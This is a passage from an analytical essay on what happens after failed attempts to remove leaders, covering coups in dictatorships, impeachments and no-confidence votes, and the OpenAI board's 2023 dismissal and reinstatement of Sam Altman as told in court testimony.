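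In 1975 a faction of the council and several army officers tried to overthrow Gaddafi and failed. He then sidelined the two bodies that could have restrained him, the council and the official party. Purges cut the council from twelve members to five, and he abolished it in 1977 after creating a more obedient congress. The army stopped recruiting on professional and technical grounds, and members of his tribe, and later of his family, moved into sensitive posts. His score rose by 62 per cent.

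Attempts against Gaddafi continued after the failed coup. In 1980 he needed East German advisers to help crush an air force unit's revolt at Tobruk. He responded by arming revolutionary committees and creating several overlapping paramilitary units, including a brigade under one of his sons. In 1993 officers from the Warfalla, a tribe that had been allied with him, took part in another coup attempt. He then relied on a single guard force to protect him.

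Gaddafi's control over the state therefore grew, although his enemies were not deterred. He learned from each failed coup which group he could no longer trust, and replaced it with a narrower one. This made another coup harder to organise, but it also left fewer people with a stake in his survival. He ruled for 36 years after the first failure, until rebels killed him in a civil war in 2011. The plotters of 1975 had made him much stronger, if strength is measured by his tenure or his control over appointments.

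### Which ministers lose their posts

Dictators also purge ministers after a failed coup, though ministers usually command no troops. Bokobza and her colleagues followed the careers of more than 23,000 cabinet members in dictatorships between 1966 and 2016. In the year after a failed coup, dictators replaced an extra 8 to 11 per cent of the cabinet compared with years without an attempt. That is two or three more ministers in a cabinet of 25.

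Dictators who survive a coup are selective about which officials they remove. Ministers responsible for defence or diplomacy are at greater risk of losing their posts, as are vice-presidents and deputy prime ministers, especially if they are new to the post or outside the dictator's party. A loyal veteran with a minor portfolio is no more likely to be removed than in a normal year. Dictators seem to target people who could lead or help the next attempt, so an official can lose a post because it is important, even if he took no part in the last one.

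*Replication of The Morning After* (Oswald, Walterskirchen and colleagues, 2023) exactly reproduced the original results using the original data and code. The results also held in most further tests, which used different statistical models and different ways of estimating uncertainty. One test added measures of how far the dictator had already protected himself against coups, for instance with armed units to balance the army. The effect on cabinets was then no longer statistically significant in the model with the most control variables, though it remained significant in the simpler ones.

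The replicators also replaced actual coup attempts with the estimated risk of one. Countries purge more when their coup risk is higher, but the link was not significant when the replicators compared different years under the same leader. The original finding for failed coups does hold in that comparison, which suggests that dictators respond to the attempt itself and not just to a dangerous period. This conclusion is tentative because the estimate of coup risk relies partly on how recently the country had its last attempt.

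Koga finds a similar pattern in the army, using data on military purges by 438 dictators in 110 countries from 1969 to 2003. Koga argues that a successful coup gives a new dictator the same opportunity to purge that a failed coup gives an incumbent. If this is right, a ruler is free to purge mainly because his opponents are disorganised, and less because he has a reputation for surviving.

### Whether purges keep a ruler in office

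Purging opponents after a failed coup may prevent another plot or provoke one. *Leader survival and purges after a failed coup d'état* (Easton and Siverson, 2018) compares how severely leaders punished their opponents after failed coups with how long they then stayed in office. Authoritarian leaders who carried out harsher purges tended to stay in office longer, but democratic leaders did not. Changes in military spending did not lengthen tenure, so buying the army's goodwill with a larger budget does not seem to work as a substitute for a purge.

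Harsh purges may go with longer tenure without causing it. A dictator can safely execute dozens of officers only if the rest of the army will obey him, and a dictator whose army obeys him would probably last longer anyway. A weak dictator may pardon the plotters because he has no choice. Easton and Siverson also recognise that purges are dangerous, because the ruler may not know who sympathised with the coup and can turn the security forces against him by punishing the wrong people.

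### The case that failure leads to reform

Clayton Thyne and Jonathan Powell reached a much more hopeful conclusion in 2016. They argued that a failed coup is a credible warning to a dictator that he has lost legitimacy and that others may try again. He can wait for the next attempt or try to regain legitimacy by opening up the political system. Even a dictator who doesn't believe in democracy may prefer the risk of losing an election to the risk of being executed. They found that in authoritarian regimes from 1950 to 2008, a failed coup in the previous three years roughly doubled the chance of a transition to democracy. The chance remained low, and they acknowledged that bad outcomes were far more common.

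Powell then re-examined the claim with Mwita Chacha and Gary Smith, and largely withdrew it. The earlier result rested on 13 transitions that followed failed coups. Six of them also followed a recent successful coup, and in another five the ruler had lost power in some other way, such as assassination or mass protest. The same ruler survived the coup and oversaw the transition only in Zambia and Madagascar.

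Even so, Madagascar is a poor example. President Didier Ratsiraka had already lifted censorship and scheduled elections when armed men seized a radio station in July 1992, and later reports identified them as followers of a radical preacher, with no clear link to the army. Zambia supports the argument better. After days of deadly protests in June 1990, President Kenneth Kaunda promised a referendum on one-party rule, and soldiers attempted a coup the next morning. Kaunda survived but then allowed multiparty elections without first holding the referendum, and lost them. The coup attempt may have led him to concede more than he had intended, although the protests had already forced him to promise the referendum.

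Powell and colleagues conclude that a failed coup usually moves a country further in the direction it was already heading. A failed coup reveals the leader's opponents and gives him an excuse to remove them, which helps a reformer as much as an autocrat. In Burkina Faso in September 2015, a faction of the presidential guard tried to stop a transition due to end in elections the following month. After the coup collapsed, the transitional parliament dissolved the guard, and voters elected a new president that November.

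President Daniel arap Moi of Kenya did the opposite after junior air force men attempted a poorly organised coup in August 1982, two months after he had made the country a one-party state by law. He replaced the heads of the air force, the police and the paramilitary police, and ended parliament's right to obtain information from the president's office. He also called an early election in 1983 to remove the supporters of Charles Njonjo, a powerful minister whom Moi's allies had accused of plotting against the president. An observer who knew only that elections followed the coup attempt might have mistaken this for liberalisation.

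Dahl and Gleditsch (2023), in *Clouds with silver linings*, instead explain the mixed results by whether the ruler also faces mass protest. They studied changes on the Polity scale, which rates political institutions from −10 (fully autocratic) to 10 (fully democratic), in all countries from 1950 to 2019. They counted only large, mainly non-violent campaigns to change the regime as protest. Among non-democracies, a failed coup without such a campaign had an estimated effect of −0.03 points in the first year, which is practically zero. A campaign without a coup added about 1.1 points, and a campaign with a failed coup added about 2.3.

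Dahl and Gleditsch argue that a ruler who faces only a divided elite can concentrate on the elite. If crowds are also protesting in the streets, ordering a divided army to shoot may bring him down, and reform becomes the safer choice. But only about 13 per cent of coup attempts occur in the same year as a protest campaign, so most failed coups lack the protests that, in their account, lead to reform.

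Their result of nearly zero need not contradict the sharp rise in personal control that Timoneda, Escribà-Folch and Chin report, because the two measures capture different things. A dictator who appoints his cousin to command the tank brigade has changed who holds power without changing the electoral law or the constitution. If most of the change happens inside the security forces, a scale that rates political institutions could easily miss it.

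### Turkey after July 2016

On 15 July 2016 a faction of the Turkish armed forces sent tanks and fighter jets into Ankara and Istanbul and attacked parliament. President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan called on citizens to take to the streets, and the attempt failed within hours. It killed 253 people and injured more than 2,700, according to official figures in Hürriyet Daily News' *Türkiye marks 10th anniversary of 2016 coup attempt* (2026). Erdoğan called the uprising "a gift from God" because it would be a reason to cleanse the army.

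The purge went far beyond the army. In nine months the authorities detained more than 113,000 people and arrested and charged more than 47,000 of them. Habtom gives later totals of 160,000 detained and 77,000 arrested and charged. Those detained included police officers, judges and civil servants. During a two-year state of emergency, the government also dismissed about 125,000 public employees by decree. The tank crews and air bases that took part could not have contained this many plotters, so most of those dismissed lost their jobs over suspected loyalties.

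In April 2017, with the emergency still in force, 51.4 per cent of voters approved a new constitutional system in a referendum. It abolished the office of prime minister and let the president appoint ministers without parliament's approval and issue decrees. Erdoğan had wanted an executive presidency for years, which fits Powell and colleagues' view that failed coups reinforce an existing path. But his party lacked the votes in parliament to call a referendum until the leader of a nationalist opposition party began to support the change in the months after the coup. The coup's failure may have won Erdoğan that support, though it probably wasn't why he wanted the new system.

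Turkey also shows that it matters whose side the crowds are on. In Dahl and Gleditsch's account, protesters demand a change of regime, which frightens the ruler into concessions. The crowds of July 2016 came out at the president's request to oppose the coup, and afterwards he could present his measures as a defence of the popular will. He still does so, describing that night as "a great victory of democracy" in a tenth-anniversary article quoted in Hürriyet Daily News' *Erdoğan says Türkiye 'stronger' 10 years after failed coup* (2026). A column published the same day, Bianet's *Asker kalkışmasının siyasi kadroları kim(ler)?* (2026), argues that the ruling bloc turned the military uprising into an opportunity but failed to make the day a national symbol.

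Erdoğan was an elected president in a country with real opposition parties, and the statistical study of personal control covers only dictatorships up to 2010, so his case can't confirm its findings. It does suggest that a leader who survives a coup attempt can also gain personal control in an electoral system if he can purge the courts and the civil service.

### How far the selection problem is solved

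Examples like these can easily be unrepresentative. A month after the Wagner mercenary group's mutiny in Russia in June 2023, Habtom used Erdoğan, Saddam Hussein and others to argue that Putin might now be harder to remove. His cases do not include Gorbachev, who fell within months of surviving a coup. Statistical studies avoid this problem by including every failed coup researchers can find, but researchers still have to show that the surviving leaders would not have gained more power anyway.

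The study of personal control partly addresses this problem by comparing each dictator with himself before the coup, so permanent differences between strong and weak rulers cannot produce its main result. Personal control scores were also flat or slightly falling beforehand, and the appendix shows no significant rise in the years before a failed coup.

Some of the increase that the study attributes to failed coups may have come from the power grabs that provoked them, because the scores are yearly and describe the situation on 1 January. In June 1967 Algeria's ruler, Houari Boumédiène, stopped convening the ruling council because his rivals had a majority on it. On 10 December he dismissed or reassigned five of its members, and four days later the army's commander, Tahar Zbiri, attempted a coup and failed. Boumédiène then abolished the general staff and took personal command of the armed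 forces. His score rose from 0.427 before the coup to 0.59 after it, but a score taken the following January would also reflect what he had done since June.

The problem would not arise if luck alone decided whether coups succeed. Bad weather and poor network connections have ruined some, but Baker and colleagues find that successful coups tend to come at times of lower economic growth and worse government performance than failed ones. The leaders who survived were therefore on average in a better position to begin with.

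This matters for the synthetic control, whose comparison group consists entirely of dictators who were later overthrown. Suppose half of the dictators who face coups are gaining power at 0.05 points a year and the other half are not gaining any. Coups succeed against 20 per cent of the first group and 80 per cent of the second. The survivors would then have been gaining an average of 0.04 points a year and the overthrown dictators 0.01, a gap of 0.03 even if surviving a coup had no effect. The synthetic control's weighting reduces this error because it favours comparison cases whose scores had been moving in the same way as the survivors', but it can't correct for a difference that had not yet shown up in the scores.

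Even if chance alone decided which coups succeeded, comparing failed coups with successful ones would not show how a failed coup compares with leaving the incumbent alone. Someone deciding whether to attempt a removal needs to know that too. The comparison is hard to make because plotters do not choose their moment at random. They often act because they expect the ruler to move against them, as Zbiri did. The tests on assassinations and civil wars make it likely that failed coups speed up the concentration of power for a year or two, especially in the army. It is not known how much of that power the ruler would have taken anyway if his opponents had stayed in their posts and done nothing.

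## What follows a failed impeachment or confidence vote

A president who survives impeachment usually has to keep working with the same legislators, whereas a dictator who survives a coup can arrest the plotters. Purging the legislators might not help the president anyway, since harsher purges after failed coups were associated with longer tenure only for authoritarian leaders. As this suggests, failure mostly does less harm to challengers in a democracy. It is harder to establish whether the attempt weakens the incumbent.

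### How often attempts fail

Between 1990 and 2018, legislators in 61 countries made at least 210 proposals to impeach a head of state, aimed at 128 different people. Of these proposals, 144 went no further than a call by some deputies, and 69 failed to reach the parliamentary agenda. Parliaments rejected impeachment 20 times and approved it 22 times, and ten heads of state lost office through impeachment. This report does not count talk of removal as an attempt, so many of the 210 proposals fall outside its definition.

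The proposals cluster in a few countries. Ukraine had 25 in those years, Nigeria 17 and South Korea 13, and some early evidence suggests that a country's first attempt makes later ones more likely. Russia had 13 in the 1990s and then none under Vladimir Putin. Its parliament more likely stopped because it lost the ability to remove the president than because it was content with him.

About 45 per cent of the new presidential democracies of 1974 to 2003 faced an impeachment attempt, as did nearly a quarter of their presidents. The political scientist Young Hun Kim finds that scandals, strong presidential powers and a hostile civil society made attempts more likely, while presidents whose parties held more seats were more likely to survive them. Kim also suggests that frequent legal attempts to remove presidents may partly explain why unconstitutional ones have become less attractive in new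 democracies. If so, even an impeachment attempt with little chance of success may do some good by giving a president's opponents an alternative to a military coup.

*The Use of Impeachment in Latin America Between 1990 and 2023* (García-Marín, 2025) counts 24 early departures against 125 elected presidents, or 19.2 per cent, and attributes half of the departures to impeachment. Both figures are somewhat high, because the 24 include stand-ins who were never elected president and the impeachments include presidents who resigned before the final vote. Nearly all of those who left early lacked a majority in congress or had fallen out with their own party. The study does not follow the presidents who survived, but it suggests that many of them always had enough votes in congress to stay in office.

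Only one of the 20 defeated impeachment votes preceded a large fall in a country's score on the Polity scale of democracy. The Central African Republic's score dropped from 5 to −1 after an attempt to impeach President Ange-Félix Patassé in 2002. A rebel general, François Bozizé, overthrew Patassé in March 2003, so the drop is not evidence that surviving the vote made Patassé powerful.

These scores are reassuring about democracy, but they rate institutions and do not measure the incumbent's own strength. A president who can no longer get a budget through congress has become weaker, even though the institutions that Polity rates are unchanged. For the same reason, the scores may not reflect a dictator's gains after a failed coup.

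Boris Yeltsin did become much stronger after a vote to remhim fell short in March 1993. That September he dissolved parliament, which then voted to depose him, and in October he had tanks shell its building. By the end of the year a new constitution had given him far wider powers, and Russia's democracy score fell. His opponents tried and failed again to remove him in 1999, and Kim notes that one of their grounds was his use of force against parliament. Yeltsin won in 1993 because the army obeyed him, so his case has as much in common with the dictators who survived coups as with other impeached presidents.

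### Why parties call votes they expect to lose

Once a vote takes place, prime ministers survive more reliably than presidents. Only about 5 per cent of no-confidence motions in 20 advanced parliamentary democracies between 1960 and 2008 brought down the government, according to Laron Williams's *Unsuccessful Success?* (2011). Williams explains the many hopeless motions as signals to voters, who cannot easily judge a government's competence. A no-confidence debate makes the front pages and lets the party that proposed it present itself as the alternative. A party risks looking foolish if it attacks a successful government, so voters can treat its willingness to attack as some evidence that the government is doing badly.

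In November 2013, Alexis Tsipras, the leader of Greece's Syriza party, used a no-confidence motion to accuse the government of causing a "social holocaust" through austerity, although even Syriza did not really expect to win the vote (Williams and Somer-Topcu, 2014, *Motions of no confidence can negatively impact upon the public’s view*). Syriza won the next election, in January 2015.

The average effect is much smaller than that example suggests. In the additional tables for *Unsuccessful Success?*, each motion is associated with a gain of about 0.3 percentage points for the party that proposed it, even when Williams excludes the motions that succeeded. Other opposition parties lose about 0.1 points per motion, and governing parties lose slightly less. A party's own motion seems to count towards both the gain and the loss, so its net gain would be about 0.2 points, or 20,000 votes in an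 election with ten million voters. The models account for only about 2 per cent of the variation in how opposition parties fare.

The gain is clearest for moderate parties and in parliaments with about four parties or fewer, though the link with the number of parties becomes uncertain when successful motions are excluded. *Cabinet Reshuffles and Parliamentary No-Confidence Motions* (Fleming, González-Bustamante and Schleiter, 2022) finds a matching pattern in when parties propose motions. Across 316 governments, a reshuffle made a motion more likely only where a few large parties dominated parliament, so that one opposition party was the obvious alternative government. This supports Williams's account of why parties propose motions, but it does not show that voters respond to them.

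Voters may be responding to whatever prompted the motion. Oppositions tend to bring these motions when the economy is shrinking or a minister is in disgrace, and a government in that position would probably lose votes anyway. Williams controls for economic growth but cannot control for every kind of trouble. The effects can also be mixed, as they were in Denmark in 1974, when Poul Hartling's minority government narrowly defeated a motion during a recession and he called an election. Most opposition parties moved further from his position, as Williams and Somer-Topcu would expect of parties distancing themselves from a failing government. But Hartling's party nearly doubled its seats, and he still lost office because he could not assemble a majority.

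These votes are common because they can be worth bringing even when they are likely to fail. In the earlier example, an overseer who would gain 100 from removal, lose 50 from failure and give up 10 to act needed a 40 per cent chance of success. An opposition party that loses a vote keeps its seats and salaries, so its loss from failure is close to zero and the threshold falls to 10 per cent. If the publicity is worth 12 whatever the result, the motion is worth bringing even with no chance of success. This would help explain why about one motion in twenty succeeds, compared with nearly half of coup attempts, since plotters who may be shot if they fail wait for better odds.

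It also means that people learn little from most of these failures. On 1 October 2026 the Czech opposition got 83 of the 101 votes it needed to bring down Andrej Babiš's coalition, which had already survived one attempt (Xinhua, *Czech gov't survives vote of no confidence*, 2026). In November the Polish parliament voted 242 to 200 against a motion to replace Donald Tusk's government (24 Orë, *Sejmi rrëzon mocionin e mosbesimit ndaj qeverisë së Tuskut*, 2026). Both results were roughly predictable from the seat counts, so neither prime minister gained much of a reputation for being hard to beat.

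### How surviving leaders fared

A failed vote can be more revealing when members of the leader's own side take part in it. The share of the necessary votes that the challengers win is a poor guide by itself:

| Leader | Failed vote | Votes for removal | Votes needed | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bill Clinton | Senate, February 1999 | 50 | 67 | Served out his term |
| Donald Trump | Senate, February 2020 | 48 | 67 | Lost the election nine months later |
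| Jacob Zuma | South African parliament, August 2017 | 177 | 201 | Resigned after six months |
| Theresa May | Conservative MPs, December 2018 | 117 | 159 | Announced her resignation after five months |
| Boris Johnson | Conservative MPs, June 2022 | 148 | 180 | Announced his resignation after one month |
| Martín Vizcarra | Peruvian Congress, September 2020 | 32 | 87 | Removed after seven weeks |

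Clinton's opponents and May's both got about three-quarters of the votes they needed. But the senators who voted against Clinton were all Republicans, who already opposed him. The MPs who voted against May belonged to her own party, and she needed their votes for a majority in parliament. A month later, many of them helped to defeat her Brexit agreement by 230 votes. Zuma's vote was secret, and about 30 members of his party appear to have voted against him or abstained. His rivals in the party learned from the result that they had more support than they had thought, much as officers do from a public broadcast during a coup.

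Most Americans supported Clinton from the beginning. His approval rating was 62 per cent in August 1998 and 71 per cent just after the House of Representatives impeached him that December, according to Pew Research Center's *Clinton's impeachment barely dented his public support*. The second figure predates his acquittal by two months, so it reflects a reaction to the attempt to remove him, not to its failure. Support for impeaching him peaked at 44 per cent only after the acquittal, though Pew's questions varied in wording. Many Americans seem to have decided that the charges had some merit once he was no longer in danger of removal.

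Republicans won the presidency and kept the House in 2000, after failing to remove Bill Clinton from office. The failed impeachment is usually said to have hurt the party badly, but The Bulwark's *Did We Learn the Wrong Lesson From the Clinton Impeachment?* argues that this harm is overblown.

Trump's approval was also high, by his standards, before his first impeachment. It averaged 43.5 per cent the day before the House vote in December 2019, his best figure in 33 months, according to The Week's *The Trump impeachment's failure before launch*. But Azari (2020) argues that impeachment damaged his personal standing and made him more dependent on the Republican Party, which left him with less influence over the response to the pandemic. These claims are compatible, because a president can become slightly more popular while owing more to the senators who acquitted him. His defeat in November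 2020 doesn't settle whether impeachment hurt him, because the pandemic and a recession came in between.

A failed attempt may also affect the presidency differently from the president. *Clinton's Impeachment Will Have Few Consequences for the Presidency* points out that several weak or failed nineteenth-century presidents helped extend the powers of the office, though they suffered heavy political damage themselves. One of them was Andrew Johnson, who escaped removal by one vote in 1868.

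Roh Moo-hyun of South Korea is the clearest case of a democratic leader gaining from a failed impeachment. The National Assembly impeached him in March 2004, which suspended him from office until the Constitutional Court could rule. Most of the public opposed the impeachment, and in the April election voters gave his small party a narrow majority. In May the court held that his offences were not grave enough for removal, and he served out his term, but his party lost its majority in by-elections in 2005.

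The failed attempt to remove Roh also made South Korea's impeachment power more usable, because the court's ruling defined the kind of violation that would justify removing a president. The court applied that test in 2017 to remove Park Geun-hye, who had let a private confidante direct government business, and it removed Yoon Suk Yeol in 2025.

The Assembly impeached Yoon on its second attempt. He declared martial law on 3 December 2024, and the Assembly overturned it within hours. On 7 December almost all of his party's members boycotted the impeachment vote, leaving 195 votes when the motion needed 200. Over the next few days, a commander told legislators that Yoon had ordered him to drag members out of the chamber, and huge crowds demanded Yoon's removal. The motion passed on 14 December with 204 votes. After the first vote, the public knew which members had boycotted it, and those members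 had to explain themselves to their constituents for a week.

These cases are not representative, because leaders who survive a vote and then govern uneventfully attract little notice. John Major called and won a party leadership contest in 1995 and stayed in office until he lost the 1997 election. Thailand's Prayut Chan-o-cha survived four no-confidence motions and remained prime minister until 2023 (The Diplomat, 2025). He had come to power in a coup, and a senate chosen under the junta had helped keep him there, so his opponents could lose repeatedly without learning anything about his support among voters.

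A leader can also survive through a bargain that does not last. French prime minister François Bayrou survived a no-confidence motion on 16 January 2025 after the Socialists won concessions and declined to support it. They had not joined his government, and European Pravda's *How Macron managed to split the left* (2025) warned at the time that the budget would be the real test. He passed that budget, but in August he called a confidence vote over the public debt, which he lost in September. Dziubińska (2025), in *Bayrou Government Collapses Following a Vote of Confidence*, says he wanted either to win a mandate to continue or to make the opposition share responsibility for the crisis.

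### Peru and the cost of constant attempts

Peru's Congress can remove a president for "permanent moral incapacity", a phrase with no settled meaning, if 87 of its 130 members agree. In December 2017 President Pedro Pablo Kuczynski survived by fewer than ten votes because an opposition faction led by Kenji Fujimori abstained. Three days later he pardoned Fujimori's father, the jailed former president. Videos then emerged that appeared to show Kuczynski's allies offering legislators favours for their votes, which strengthened the case for a second attempt to remove him. He resigned in March 2018, the day before the second vote.

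His successor, Vizcarra, looked safe in September 2020, when only 32 members voted to remove him. In the following weeks the press reported testimony that he had taken bribes as a regional governor, and in November 105 members voted to remove him. Many Peruvians saw his removal as a power grab by a corrupt Congress, and mass protests forced out his replacement, Manuel Merino, within a week. Pedro Castillo, elected in 2021, survived two attempts to remove him. In December 2022, hours before a third vote, he tried to dissolve Congress, which removed him the same day. Dina Boluarte then survived several motions before Congress removed her in October 2025.

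All this has harmed Peru. García-Marín describes weak presidents, frequent changes of ministers, and doubt from the start about how long a president will last. Presidents who expect to leave office soon have little reason to begin reforms that take years. García-Marín also cites an "impeachment trap", in which removing a president leaves the underlying problems unresolved and the country soon faces another crisis.

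Castillo's last move suggests a further danger. He may have attacked Congress partly because restraint no longer seemed to protect him. The opposition had begun trying to remove him within months of his taking office, so the threat no longer depended much on his conduct. In Myerson's terms, the probability of punishment had become nearly the same for good behaviour as for bad.

### What challengers keep after losing

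Legislators who fail to remove a leader can start their next attempt from a better position. They normally keep their seats, unless party leaders can take them away, as Sri Lanka's president did in 1991 by expelling dissidents. They also keep their evidence, and an inquiry or a frightened witness may add to it. Yoon and Vizcarra both lost a second vote within weeks, after new testimony changed enough legislators' minds. Zuma's and Johnson's rivals learned from the failed votes how much support they had.

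However, the threat of removal can become less useful when an attempt can easily be repeated. After Trump's first acquittal, the legal scholar Michael Gerhardt told The Washington Times (2020) that impeachment was no longer an effective check on presidential misconduct. The House impeached Trump again in January 2021. Seven Republican senators voted to convict him, but the total of 57 votes was ten short of conviction. He returned to the presidency in 2025. By this point the problem was that the result was predictable, since no American president has lost office through a Senate trial.

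In September 2026 the House voted 232 to 147 to dismiss another impeachment resolution, which Democrat Al Green had brought over alleged abuses by immigration agencies. Democratic leaders voted "present" and said that impeachment required a thorough investigation first, according to News Radio 1200 WOAI's *Democrat Effort To Impeach Trump Fails In House* (2026). *House quashes another Trump impeachment push with Dem help* (Solender, 2026) reports that some Democrats privately resented the vote as a distraction. A single member can force such a vote and gain credit with supporters, even though it hurts the whole party if the public stops taking impeachment seriously.

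### Rules against a second vote

Some constitutions and party rules bar a new attempt for a period after a failure. In Tanzania, for example, legislators who fail to remove the president cannot try again for twenty months. Suppose that bringing a motion still means a loss of 10 for the challengers and a gain of 12 from publicity, that success would bring them a further 100, and that losing the right to try again would be a loss of 20. The motion is then worth bringing only if it has at least a 15 per cent chance of success. Without the bar, it would be worth bringing even with no chance of success. The rule should therefore discourage empty motions, but it also makes an incumbent relatively safe for a period after surviving a challenge.

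The effect of a limit on repeat attempts depends on what it forbids. Bulgaria's constitution prohibits a second no-confidence motion on the same grounds within six months, so the opposition can find new grounds. In July 2025 Rosen Zhelyazkov's government survived its third vote in a row, this time over fiscal policy, when only 54 of 240 members voted to remove it. The opposition had already tabled a fourth motion, according to BNR's *Political scientist Assoc. Prof. Burudzhieva* (2025). Only two of roughly 25 motions since 1991 have passed, according to BTA's *No Confidence Motions (1991-2025)*. Zhelyazkov nevertheless resigned that December, after weeks of mass protests and shortly before a vote on another motion.

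A stricter bar on repeat attempts can protect officials who deserve to face a vote, because a weak early complaint can block a stronger later one. The Philippine constitution allows only one impeachment proceeding against the same official in a year. In 2005 a lawyer filed a weak complaint against President Gloria Macapagal Arroyo, and her allies in the House used the rule to block a stronger one from the opposition. In July 2025 the Supreme Court relied partly on the same rule to void the impeachment of Vice-President Sara Duterte, because the House had shelved three earlier complaints.

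Conservative Party rules gave May and Johnson twelve months' immunity from another confidence vote by their MPs, but neither lasted that long as party leader. Johnson's ministers resigned in such numbers that he could not fill the vacancies. The possibility of a second formal vote therefore cannot be the only thing that weakens a leader who survives the first. However, the committee of MPs that ran the votes could change the rule, and it considered doing so in both cases. Both leaders might also have fallen without the first vote, since May had no majority for her Brexit policy and a new scandal hit Johnson within weeks.

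South Korea's National Assembly cannot reconsider a rejected motion in the same session. After the first impeachment vote on Yoon failed, the opposition arranged for a new session to begin four days later and announced that it would reintroduce the motion every week until it passed.

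## How OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman and then lost

OpenAI's board voted to dismiss Sam Altman in November 2023. Within days, three of the four directors who had voted for the dismissal agreed to leave the board, and the board then reinstated him. By contrast, legislators who fail to remove a leader usually keep their seats and can try again.

The episode is unusually well documented because Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and left in 2018, sued the company in 2024 over its turn from charity to business. Most of the people involved in the episode testified under oath, and much of their testimony became public in late 2025 and at a trial in Oakland, California, in April and May 2026.

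### A board that nobody could vote out

OpenAI began in 2015 as a charity with a mission to ensure that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI at least as capable as people, benefits all of humanity. In 2019 it created a for-profit arm to raise money, but the charity's board kept control of both. When it announced Altman's dismissal, OpenAI (2023) stressed that most directors were independent and that the independent directors held no equity.

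In 2023, few chief executives were legally easier to dismiss than Sam Altman. OpenAI had no shareholders who could replace the directors for dismissing a popular chief executive. Piedmont Exedra reported that David Schizer, a nonprofit governance expert hired by Musk's lawyers, told the jury that a charity has no owners. Microsoft had invested $13 billion but had no vote. OpenAI changed its structure in October 2025.

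The board had six members. Three were OpenAI executives: Altman, president Greg Brockman, who also chaired the board, and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The independent directors were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora, Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur, and Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher at Georgetown University. If Altman and Brockman opposed a dismissal, all four other members would have to vote for it.

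In a deposition in October 2025, Sutskever said he had considered Altman's removal for at least a year. He would not call this planning, because removal wasn't feasible while most directors were clearly friendly with Altman. Several directors left in 2023 for unrelated reasons, which changed the balance of the board.

The balance of votes on the board could have shifted back in Altman's favour. In October 2023 Toner published an article that criticised OpenAI and, as Sutskever remembers it, praised its rival Anthropic. Sutskever testified that he and Altman discussed whether she should leave the board, and that he at one point supported the idea. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern, quoted in Willison (2023), argued that her removal would have given Altman a temporary majority, which he could have made permanent by appointing directors who agreed with him. If Gwern is right, the independent directors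 stood to lose power by waiting, as Pakistan's army chief did in 1999. This may be why they acted as soon as they had the votes, before they had secured much else.

### The memo and the directors' own complaints

The independent directors asked Sutskever for evidence. He thinks D'Angelo probably asked whether he had screenshots. In a 52-page memo, Sutskever accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. He also wrote a memo about Brockman. He sent the Altman memo to the three independent directors in a disappearing email because he feared a leak. He kept it from Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions "disappear". He thought dismissal was the right response.

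Most or all of the screenshots in Sutskever's memo came from Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer, as did much of its other material. For example, Sutskever claimed in the memo that Altman had been forced out of his earlier job running the start-up investor Y Combinator for similar behaviour. He had heard this from Murati, who had heard it from another executive, and he did not check it with that executive. He suggested colleagues the directors could question, but didn't know whether anyone had done so. He said "it didn't occur to me" to talk to several of the people named in the memo, and he had not done so.

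One of the accusations concerned safety. According to Futurism's *Under Oath*, Murati testified that Altman had wrongly told her that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to bypass the internal board that reviewed models before release. The memo included a similar dispute over GPT-4 Turbo. Under questioning, Sutskever admitted that he did not know whether the model had gone through the review, and that he had not really known whether Altman wanted it to. He now thought second-hand knowledge was "an invitation for further investigation".

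The directors had complaints of their own. Robertson, Lopatto and Field (2026) reported from the courtroom that Toner learned of ChatGPT's release from screenshots on Twitter and concluded that Altman was not motivated to help the board oversee him. Shivon Zilis, a director at the time of that release, said the whole board had voiced "extreme concern" about it. McCauley described resistance to oversight, lies, and worries that senior managers brought to the board. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* lists the deployment of GPT-4 in India as another warning sign.

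Toner testified that no single act led to the dismissal. The directors were responding to a pattern, which is a good reason to stop trusting someone but is hard to explain quickly to outsiders, because each episode can look minor or have an innocent explanation, like the cousin's promotion in Svolik's model. If the board had instead caught Altman hiding one important document, it would have had less evidence but an easier case to present.

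Altman disputes the accusation of dishonesty. He told the court that he was "an honest and trustworthy businessperson" and that he felt bad about the "misunderstandings" with the board.

### Five days in November

On Thursday 16 November 2023, Sutskever and the three independent directors signed a document that ended Altman's employment and made Murati interim chief executive. According to Altman, whose account Lopatto and Field (2026) reported from the trial, the directors told him only that he had not been consistently candid and refused to explain why. He says he warned them that announcing the decision in a blog post would cause chaos, and that they told him it was too late to stop it.

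Friday's announcement gave the public one sentence of explanation, which said that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and had hindered its work. The directors wrote that they anticipated "a seamless transition". They also removed Brockman from the board but expected him to stay on as president. He quit the same day, and SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023) reported that three more people left, including the director of research, Jakub Pachocki.

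Over the weekend the directors discussed Altman's possible return with him. McCauley heard reports that he and Brockman were phoning employees to say there had been "an evil coup". On Sunday Altman posted a photograph of himself at OpenAI's offices wearing a visitor's badge. Murati pushed to rehire Altman and Brockman, according to Fortune (2023), but that night the board told staff that Altman was not coming back and replaced her with Emmett Shear, former head of the video-streaming site Twitch. The board said in a new statement that Altman's lack of transparency had undermined its ability to supervise the company.

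A few hours later Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research unit there. OpenAI's staff responded in a letter that they might join the two men, and would do so "imminently" unless every director resigned and Altman and Brockman were reinstated. By 5.10 p.m. Eastern time on Monday, 738 of about 770 employees had signed, according to *OpenAI Staff Threaten to Quit Unless Board Resigns*, and the total later passed 750. Murati was the first signatory. Sutskever also signed, and wrote publicly that he deeply regretted his part in the board's actions.

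After Sutskever changed his mind, three of the four remaining directors still had not. No court had overruled them, and no shareholder had the power to do so. The board nevertheless agreed on Tuesday 21 November to take Altman back.

### Where the dismissal could have held

A better explanation might have won the directors some time. Nadella testified that nobody had warned him and that he could not get clear answers about why the board had acted, according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*. He wondered whether "jealousies" were involved. Two days after the dismissal, Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, could give colleagues only "our best understanding of what was going on", in an email published by Internal Tech Emails. The directors had a 52-page memo, but staff complained in their letter that the board had never provided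 any written evidence.

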